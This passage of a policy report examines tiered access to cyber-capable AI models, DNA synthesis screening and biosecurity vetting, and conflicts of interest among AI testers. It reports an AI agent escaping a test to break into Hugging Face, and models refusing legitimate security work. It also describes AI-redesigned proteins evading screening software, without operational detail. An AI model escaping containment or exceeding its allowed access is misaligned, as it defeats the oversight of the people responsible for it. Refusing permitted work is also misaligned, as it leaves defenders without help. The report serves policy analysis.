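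Anthropic said it could not yet widen access much further because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. In August it found a partial workaround. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that use Mythos 5, a successor that the US government had ordered suspended in June, without letting customers give it instructions. A customer might submit code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but could not ask the model to write an attack. This suits the small water company better than direct access to the model, but does little for a researcher who must build an attack to test whether a flaw is real.

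### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered a single level of access to weaker models. The program now uses tiered access, which gives more capable or less restricted versions of a tool to users who pass stricter vetting. Glasswing members move into the top tier. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of the start of December.

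| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack software | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight software | Up to 25 |

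All applicants describe their security work and prove who they are. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and confirm that their staff need more than a password to log in. They must also replace their API keys, the codes that let other software use the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for Defense Access and require a login method that resists phishing. These rules make it harder for criminals to bypass vetting by stealing an approved user's login.

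Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. An established testing firm must show one public credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such a credential can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises testing services and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a redacted contract or report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

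A five-person firm that tests other companies' systems, for example, would apply for Red Team Access. If it meets the conditions for Defense Access, the lower tier, it gets that while it waits. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is causing delays. Approval covers only the firm's own code and systems, so working for clients requires a second approval, which takes about another week. The firm's staff must operate the model themselves and give clients only finished work that they have reviewed. If the firm wants to sell a tool that lets clients type their own instructions to the model, it cannot yet apply.

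Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system so nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. The model's safeguards on other subjects, such as biology, stay on. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government. The company says most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, because Defense Access already covers protecting their systems.

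Companies can reject applicants who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said in the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers whether local law could force an organisation to hand over its access, and whether someone might divert the model's abilities to other uses. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Microsoft used similar reasoning when it restricted its early-warning programme in 2025. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. It may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Longpre and colleagues objected to companies keeping such discretion when they promise legal protection to people who test AI models.

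### What Daybreak unlocks

In August 2026 OpenAI split its own programme, by then part of a wider security service called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier offers general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen ordinary users' security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for security work. Approved individuals can join either tier, so an independent researcher who writes exploits can apply for Daybreak Red but not for Anthropic's Red Team Access.

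OpenAI checks users' identities, requires legal statements about how they will work, restricts use to approved purposes and monitors accounts. Since September it has required individuals to log in with a hardware key, a small physical device, so that a guessed or stolen password is not enough to get in. When it launched the pilot, OpenAI barred even trusted users from stealing data, making or spreading malicious software, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing.

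The company also measured how much its tiers change what a model will do. It wrote a set of requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login system, and counted how many each model completed.

| Model and type of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
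| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue makes almost no difference to this kind of work because, although it removes the filters, OpenAI has also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. The earlier special model also refused or otherwise failed to complete over 40% of them, even though its users had passed the stricter checks. OpenAI acknowledges that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals.

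OpenAI chose test requests near the limit of what it allows, so the table does not show that ordinary safeguards block 98.5% of legitimate defensive work. One example is a request for a program that gets past a Mac's password protection and reads data stored by the browser, which a criminal would want at least as much as a tester would. The test also leaves out routine work such as reviewing code or investigating a break-in, for which OpenAI recommends Blue. A better test would combine ordinary tasks from working security teams with requests from real attackers and report how often a safeguard stopped each group.

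At first, the main benefit of Daybreak Red was fewer refusals rather than greater skill. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber in OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, apparently because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at some other tasks, including turning known flaws into working attacks. That changed on 5 November, when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that OpenAI says the model beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Defenders excluded from the upper tier therefore lose more capability than they did in the summer.

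### Google's early access

Google started later and made governments a high priority. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program on 2 September as limited access for governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* also gives healthcare providers and telecommunications companies as examples of high-priority defenders. Some partners can use a security version of Google's Gemini model inside CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs flaws in code.

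Fairwind gives selected defenders each new model before other customers. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to them first, and they could use it without guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 1 October 2026). Vetted defenders also got the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, first, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 29 October 2026). *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google had opened Carbon to paying developers and businesses by 10 November.

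Twelve days is a short head start compared with the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows for fixing a single flaw. Vetted defenders may keep an advantage for longer than twelve days, because the general release could have safeguards that their version lacks. Google also has a separate version with stronger security abilities, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. In November, Google was offering early access to that version to Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and critical infrastructure operators, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*.

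### Watching approved users, and the model

A company that lifts its safeguards needs another way to notice misuse. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it keep their data. Automated systems flag suspicious activity and people review the flags. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep that exemption for work on their own systems. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the records on cloud servers they control.

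Keeping records of how customers use these models creates a risk for defenders. A security tester's sessions may describe flaws that a client has not yet repaired, which would make the records attractive to thieves. But without records, a company would struggle to tell whether an approved user had begun attacking systems without permission. In April, OpenAI warned that its most permissive models might not be available to customers who wanted it to keep no data. It was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it can see less about who is using them and why.

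Users may also suspect that a company will use the records for purposes other than safety. In late October OpenAI told members that data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts would help "improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Security professionals objected that their work could train models that would compete with their own businesses, an understandable concern given the message's wording. Matin, whom Johnson describes as OpenAI's safety lead, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company meant to use the data only to prevent abuse. A promise to use safety records only for safety would be easier to trust if someone outside the company could check it.

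A model can exceed its limits even when its user has been vetted. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test, and no malicious customer was involved. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of that incident, to teach it which systems it could touch. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for high-risk actions, and the company monitors it for signs that it is breaking rules. OpenAI advises customers to run such models in isolated environments and to have a separate review step approve risky actions. Without these precautions, an approved tester could cause a break-in by accident.

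### More flaws than anyone can fix

Glasswing's roughly 50 original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. From April to July 2026, the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws. The second total also includes less severe flaws, so comparing the two doesn't show how much serious discoveries increased. Both totals count flaws found, whether or not they were fixed.

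Anthropic accepted in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* makes the same point, saying that vulnerability reports "on their own, do not protect anyone". This is a problem for the main argument for a short list of users, which is that Anthropic's partners could use their early access to repair important software before attackers had similar models. If the partners can't make the repairs in time, they will know about many flaws but have little extra protection.

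Suppose defenders have a six-month lead over attackers, and each month they find 1,000 serious flaws and repair 300. When attackers catch up, defenders will have found 6,000 flaws and repaired 1,800, leaving 4,200 open. If a better model doubles the rate of discovery but not the rate of repair, they will still have repaired 1,800, and 10,200 will be open. Doubling the rate of repair instead would protect far more people. Extra discoveries would help mainly by letting defenders choose the most dangerous flaws to fix first.

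Nobody knows how long the lead is. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese models trail by four to seven months. If that is right, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November 2026. Google released its own security model through Fairwind in September, five months after Glasswing began. SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reported that the model beat Mythos 5 on a test of spotting flaws in code written in C and C++, two common programming languages.

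Someone might steal a long list of unrepaired flaws, as criminals have stolen commercial attack software. Publishing many fixes at once could also help attackers target users who are slow to update.

In some cases, maintainers can fix flaws as quickly as AI models find them. OpenAI told reporters in November that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and had written exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It said maintainers had since patched all of them. Both projects have many experienced developers, and Firefox can update itself on most users' machines. A small library with one volunteer, or the software in a hospital device, is much harder to fix. The rclone maintainer mentioned earlier was already struggling with 40 reports a month.

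The companies have responded by paying for repairs as well as discoveries. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund of credits for patching open-source projects and automating that work. OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet, an initiative founded with the security firm Trail of Bits to help maintainers deal with flaws that AI tools have found. OpenAI also said in April that its Codex Security tool had helped fix over 3,000 serious flaws. Credits for an AI model can pay for writing a patch, but a maintainer still has to find time to check that it works and doesn't break something else.

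### Who is still left out

Independent researchers have had some of the clearest reasons to complain. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic now admits individuals to Defense Access and aims to decide within two days, but it warns that the model may refuse even approved users' requests for work that their tier allows. It gives no figure for how often this happens. Individuals still cannot get Red Team Access, however good their record. A researcher could register a company and apply through it, but the researcher's personal credits would not count. The company would need a credential in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a flaw, or else a year's registration and a second certified tester. Requiring an organisation makes sense if Anthropic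 needs one to run background checks and control devices, but it excludes some of the people who have traditionally found the flaws that companies missed.

In April, open-source maintainers' access depended largely on belonging to a well-known foundation or company. They can now join Defense Access as individuals, but only on a paid plan, and the cheapest plan charges extra for Mythos. These charges matter because a volunteer whose code runs in thousands of products may earn nothing from it. OpenAI said in April that it had given over 1,000 open-source projects free security scanning.

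Small organisations that can't use a powerful model safely need a different kind of help. OpenAI concedes in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that too many defenders still lack access to the best models. It is trying to reach some of them through security and consulting firms, such as Accenture and IBM, that already serve many customers. Since June it has let participating security companies build its models into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, along with training and technical help, under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Anthropic has opened applications for products that hide the model from the customer, but it was not yet reviewing those applications in October.

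This route favours large suppliers. A big consulting firm can complete a separate application for each service and have a company officer approve it. A start-up with a new idea for a security product may receive the model months after its larger competitors. OpenAI promised not to pick winners and losers, but any company that chooses partners does so to some extent.

Access is also uneven across countries. By June OpenAI had partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. Most of the governments it named are wealthy US allies. Glasswing's new members came from more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said it wanted to reach many more. A power company in a smaller country may run the same equipment as one in Germany and face the same attackers. It can apply for Defense Access. But if it wants to run the most dangerous tests on its own grid,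 its application goes to Anthropic and the US government, and its own government has no formal role in the decision.

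## How does biosecurity check people, orders and sensitive research?

Governments do much more to control who may handle dangerous pathogens than who may use an AI model that can hack. The United States began controlling transfers of the most dangerous pathogens in the 1990s, and it now has rules for the DNA that researchers order. In 2011 a government panel tried to limit who could read two papers on bird flu. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide which scientists may use their strongest models for biology.

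| Model | What the check covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US select agent programme | The laboratory, and each person who can reach the pathogen | Two government agencies, with the FBI |
| DNA synthesis screening | The customer, and the sequence ordered | The company that sells the DNA |
| H5N1 review, 2011–2012 | The details in a paper, and who may read them | Two journals, on a government panel's advice |
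| Managed access to biological AI | The scientist, their institution and their planned work | The AI developer |

### Registered laboratories and background checks

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin, such as the Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax, that the US government considers a severe threat to people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the select agent programme. Before a laboratory can hold a select agent, it must register and say where it will keep the agent and who will have access. It must also name a responsible official, who answers to the government for the laboratory's compliance. The laboratory can send samples only to registered recipients, and the government must approve each transfer first.

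The FBI checks each person with access, using their fingerprints and searching criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The law excludes several groups, including fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes and most citizens of countries the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Approval normally lasts three years. For the most dangerous agents, employers must also judge whether a person is suitable before giving them access, and then watch for worrying changes in their behaviour.

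The government added that last requirement in 2012, after a case that a records check would probably have missed. In 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax that killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who handled the bacterium in his work on anthrax vaccines. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, almost any vetting system would have approved the attacker.

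The programme covers only a little over 200 organisations, so inspectors can visit them and the FBI can check every worker. But it controls physical samples, and a skilled laboratory may be able to make some viruses without one.

### How DNA companies screen an order

Researchers routinely order DNA from companies, which build the requested sequence chemically and post it to them. In 2002 a team made poliovirus this way, without a natural sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces today's safeguards to that experiment. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily.

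IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out that a DNA order shows what someone wants and who they are, so a company can check both. Software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software compares both the DNA itself and the protein it would produce, because different stretches of DNA can carry instructions for the same protein. The company separately verifies the customer's identity and institution and checks that their stated purpose makes sense.

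A match does not automatically lead to a refusal. A university laboratory that studies a dangerous virus may have a good reason to order part of it, and someone at the company has to judge whether it does. False alarms make this review expensive. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, a standard program for comparing sequences, in which about a third of results wrongly indicated a resemblance to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

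Certificates can spare approved researchers some of these delays. SecureDNA, a free screening service, lets an institution's biosafety officer certify that a particular scientist may order particular restricted sequences. The service lets those sequences through for that scientist and still stops other restricted sequences. The DNA supplier doesn't have to investigate the same laboratory every time, and the person who vouches for the scientist knows the work. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024) describes how SecureDNA also aims to keep its list of hazards secret from customers and their orders secret from SecureDNA, because the list could guide an attacker and an order may contain a drug company's trade secrets.

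### Good software, careless sellers

Screening software does well in tests on known threats. NIST, the US standards agency, sent tool developers a set of sequences without telling them which ones it considered dangerous. According to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified over 97% of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool, often because its developer defined a dangerous sequence differently.

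The companies that sell DNA did far worse when researchers placed real orders. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. They disguised the orders in simple ways, and 36 of the 38 companies sent the fragments.

The fragments were harmless on their own, and turning them into a virus would have taken considerable skill. Still, the two results differ sharply. NIST gave undisguised sequences to software developers, whereas the MIT team tested the whole process from order to delivery, including whether anyone questions the customer. A good screening tool does little if the seller doesn't use it or ignores its results.

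*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets targets for 2030. More than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. DNA should remain cheap and easy to buy for legitimate customers, and attackers should not be able to work out easily which companies might let an order through. A tester who accepts this last target can put pressure on the industry by publishing the number of companies that failed, but has to give their names privately to the companies or to a regulator, because publishing them would mainly help attackers choose where to order.

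### From voluntary checks to funding rules

*Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Wheeler et al., 2024) reports that no country legally required companies to screen DNA orders in 2024. A US framework issued that year set conditions for federally funded buyers but relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they complied. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced that framework with a policy that has independent checks and penalties.

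Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers on a public list. To get on the list, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep its records for at least eight years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

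According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NIST will also run mock attacks on the software and the suppliers. Testing the suppliers would cover the problem the MIT team exposed, because a supplier with excellent software could still fail. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives a university a strong reason to supervise its laboratories.

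The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory. As with commercial attack software, the maker can't see what the customer does with the machine once it has left the factory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends building tamper-resistant screening into the machines. Under the new rules, new machines must run only jobs that verified software has approved, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

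Older machines remain in use, and the government encourages manufacturers to take them back but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University raised this concern in comments to *Science*, which 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. She also pointed out that scientists can alter a pathogen in many ways without making its DNA from scratch. Esvelt welcomed the policy but worried about very short orders and customers who split their orders among several companies. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money for the work in time.

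The policy's largest gap is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them can skip the checks and charge less than a more careful competitor. Major US synthesis companies have endorsed a law covering the whole market, and GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening. S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House would go further than the White House policy. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills into one law that covers every supplier selling to US or foreign customers.

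Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that US rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign companies will want to keep selling to American laboratories. This seems plausible for large exporters, but a company with only local customers has no such reason to screen.

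### Two bird flu papers

A journal can't recall a paper once people have read it, unlike a DNA order, which the company can stop before delivery. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*. H5N1 seldom infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with a confirmed infection. The results could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but they might also help someone start a pandemic.

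The US government had funded both studies. In December 2011 its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board proposed giving the full versions to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need. It could only advise, and the journals said they would consider the cuts if the government created a workable way to share the missing parts.

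Nobody managed to create a system for sharing the full papers with only some flu researchers. Someone would have had to hold the papers, decide which researchers worldwide qualified and stop them from passing the details on. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that this could not be done quickly. They preferred to delay the papers and then publish them in full.

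The plan also faced political and legal problems. The research was based on viruses from Vietnam and Indonesia, and governments had agreed only the year before on a system for sharing flu samples and the benefits of studying them. Withholding results from countries that had supplied samples could have discouraged them from sending more. Export rules generally exempt open research, but a paper restricted to selected readers could lose that exemption, and sending it to a scientist abroad might then need a licence. The first Wassenaar rules on attack software later had the same perverse effect.

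The attempt also came late. Before the board made its recommendation, Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts.

In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers. Fouchier had made clear that ferrets which caught the virus through the air did not die of it, and the board had heard more about how the findings could help monitor wild viruses. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. The Dutch government still required Fouchier to obtain an export licence, which he did under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

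The US government responded by reviewing research earlier. A policy issued that March told funding agencies to look for dangerous experiments among the projects they supported, so they could change or stop them before they produced results that somebody would want to hide. But it is hard to define in advance what counts as dangerous. When the government issued new rules on risky pathogen research in 2026, even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

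### Testing DNA screening against AI designs

A team led by Microsoft researchers faced a similar publication problem in 2025, but arranged for somebody to hold the sensitive material before their paper came out. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI could redesign a dangerous protein so that screening software no longer recognised it. Most such software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI design tools can change much of a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its shape, which largely determines what the protein does.

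The team chose 72 proteins of concern, including toxins and parts of viruses, and used freely available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants. They ran the variants through four screening tools. They never physically made the proteins, and instead used predictions of each variant's structure to judge which were most likely to still work.

Before the fix, the tools differed widely, and thousands of variants got past at least some of them. The researchers told the tools' developers privately, and the developers wrote and installed updates before the paper appeared, much as in coordinated disclosure of a software flaw. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the study by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. An attacker might still need only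 one of the remaining 3% to work, though they would have no easy way of knowing which.

Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that the danger was smaller than the computer test implied. The design tools could not easily make proteins that both worked and differed enough from the originals to escape the updated software.

The team then tested whether the updated tools could also recognise short pieces of the redesigned sequences. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 redesigned sequences into about 700,000 pieces of various lengths. Two of the four tools stayed reliable down to roughly 50 nucleotides, the shortest orders that the new US policy covers. Another tool missed more as the pieces got shorter, and the fourth flagged too many harmless sequences. Newer versions of these last two tools did better.

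To compare the tools, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which penalises misses as well as false alarms. If *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that a tool classifies correctly, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of misses, then:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

The four tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 at 50 nucleotides, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A company choosing screening software could therefore get much weaker protection from one product than from another, even though every tool in NIST's test of ordinary sequences did well.

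The later study began with sequences that at least three of the four tools had already caught when whole, so it provides little evidence about variants that had escaped the first time. Several of the researchers also worked for companies that make or use screening software. Their cooperation made quick repairs possible, but it means this was not independent verification. The researchers expect the current approach to fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence would do might catch these, but none is ready for use.

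### The custodian of the dangerous data

The full data could help other scientists improve screening but also help someone defeat it. *Science* agreed to publish the 2025 paper without the most sensitive material, which went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, described the arrangement in October 2025.

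IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how much harm it could do. Low-risk summaries are in the lowest tier, more detailed technical data are above them, and the software that produced the variants is in the most restricted tier. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Before they receive anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

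The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material more widely once it no longer poses much risk, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Researchers who keep sensitive data on their own computers rarely plan for either. The team used IBBIS again for the data from its 2026 study.

This system solved a problem that the H5N1 panel could not, but the Microsoft team had an easier task. The panel had to find a custodian during an international dispute, for papers that health officials in many countries needed. The Microsoft team had time to prepare, far fewer people needed its data, and the developers had already received what they needed to repair their tools. IBBIS was not fully independent of the research, because Tessa Alexanian, who worked there, co-wrote the paper. She would have understood the risks well, but an applicant who wanted to challenge the paper's findings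 might prefer someone else to decide on their request.

### How biologists get stronger AI models

Biological AI ranges from small programs that predict how two proteins interact to general models that can help plan experiments. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 20 experts, defines four levels of risk and recommends matching the checks to the level. A simple protein predictor might need no checks. Users of a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and on laboratory data about what those genomes do might have to document each project and show that their institution supervises it.

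For risky models, NTI's framework favours structured access through the developer's servers over downloads, which are much harder to restrict. Server access also helps scientists who don't have powerful computers. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA from across the living world, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Other researchers later showed that further training could restore some of the missing ability.

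General-purpose AI companies already check biologists in several ways. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main models for legitimate life sciences work, and asks about the organisation and its plans. OpenAI recommends GPT-Rosalind, available through a separate route, to organisations that need its strongest biological abilities. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. OpenAI admits that its ordinary safeguards can considerably hinder researchers doing useful work.

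Anthropic has been stricter with its strongest models. Before the company released Claude Mythos 5.2, its *Expanding support for scientists* told biology and chemistry researchers that they would have to use its less powerful Opus models. Its Claude Fable models were blocking professional questions about biology and drug development. Anthropic was also working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to Mythos models, and had enrolled the first participants.

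Scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which is open to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. The announcement does not specify what an applicant must prove, whereas Anthropic's programme for security professionals lists detailed conditions for each tier. A small laboratory would struggle to tell from the announcement whether it could be approved.

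Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so comparing their results partly shows how much the restrictions limit legitimate work. On a general test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a difference a physicist would barely notice. But a biologist designing a new drug might find Fable unusable, because its safeguards block some work that the test does not measure.

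### What software could borrow from biology

The select agent programme makes a named person responsible for each laboratory, and the new DNA policy allows penalties against an institution for what one of its researchers does. Software gatekeepers could similarly ask a security firm that receives unpublished attack code to name an employee who tracks every copy and must explain any leak. This would give the firm a reason to take care after it has passed the initial check. It would suit companies better than independent researchers, who have nobody else to answer for them, although a university or professional body could sponsor some of them.

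An outside custodian like IBBIS could also hold dangerous material from AI research, such as accurate answers that a jailbreak has produced. Researchers now often handle requests for access themselves, as the LightShed team does for its code that removes image cloaks. They may lack the time to check applicants, and they may change jobs. A custodian could apply the same rules to everyone for years, but it would need funding.

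The tests of DNA companies offer even more useful lessons for software. AI companies now publish the conditions for joining some of their programmes, but outsiders can't easily tell how well staff apply them. NIST or a similar body could submit false applications, some from invented companies and some from real ones with an implausible purpose, and count how many succeed. It could also submit genuine applications from small firms and independent researchers to see how often the checks reject people who should pass. The MIT test found a failure that nobody could have seen by reading the DNA companies' rules, and AI companies may have similar failures.

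Other parts of the biosecurity system depend on physical goods. A laboratory can lock a freezer, and a DNA company can refuse to ship an order. Someone with the instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But anyone who copies a working attack program can use it immediately, so vetting helps much less after a leak like Cobalt Strike's.

The FBI can check every worker at a couple of hundred organisations every three years, but Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need advanced security tools. DNA screening is a better model at that scale, because software handles ordinary orders and people examine only the suspicious ones. An AI company can do much the same with requests to a model on its own servers, though a request to find flaws in code reveals less about its purpose than an order for part of a dangerous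 virus.

Software defenders can often repair a weakness within days or weeks, whereas developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes many months at best. A 90-day disclosure deadline would be reckless for instructions that make a virus more dangerous, because people would be no better protected when it passed.

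## When does keeping out testers employed by AI companies weaken verification?

Like the company researchers who tested DNA screening, testers employed or funded by companies that build AI models may have useful skills but also a stake in the result. Excluding them may keep a company from learning of a weakness it would exploit, or it may leave that weakness for an attacker to find first.

### Independence from the maker and from attackers

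Verification is independent when testers do not rely on the tool's maker for access, pay or permission to publish. Testers can meet that standard and still work for someone who wants to defeat the tool. For example, a researcher at an image-generator company can test Glaze independently of its makers, but the researcher's employer is a likely attacker.

The makers of a cloak have the opposite conflict of interest. They gain nothing from removing it from artists' pictures, but a bad test result would embarrass them. A company that tests its own AI model has the same conflict. Its results may be accurate, but outsiders can't tell whether it left out an unflattering one.

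The likely attackers also differ from tool to tool. AI companies are among the attackers that an image cloak is meant to stop. Criminals and foreign spies are most likely to misuse a model that can hack. A rival AI company has little reason to do so, but it has a commercial conflict of interest because it may win customers if the model looks unsafe.

| Tester and tool | Independent of the maker? | Independent of likely attackers? |
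|---|---|---|
| A cloak's makers, testing their own cloak | No | Yes |
| An image-generator company's employee, testing a cloak | Yes | No |
| An academic with no AI company funding, testing a cloak | Yes | Yes |
| An AI company, testing its own model | No | Yes |
| A rival AI company, testing that model | Yes | Usually, but it may gain from a bad result |

Many academics don't fit exactly into any of these rows because they take grants, computing credits or internships from AI companies. A gatekeeper who excludes AI-affiliated testers has to decide how much of this support disqualifies someone.

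### Reasons to exclude company testers, and to admit them

The best reason to exclude these testers is that their employers can use what they learn. A confidentiality agreement may not prevent this, because a researcher will remember why the defence failed and outsiders would probably never learn of a breach. Employers also often review their researchers' papers before publication, so a company could delay a finding that hurts it and rush out one that hurts a competitor. Even accurate results can mislead if a company publishes only its rivals' failures.

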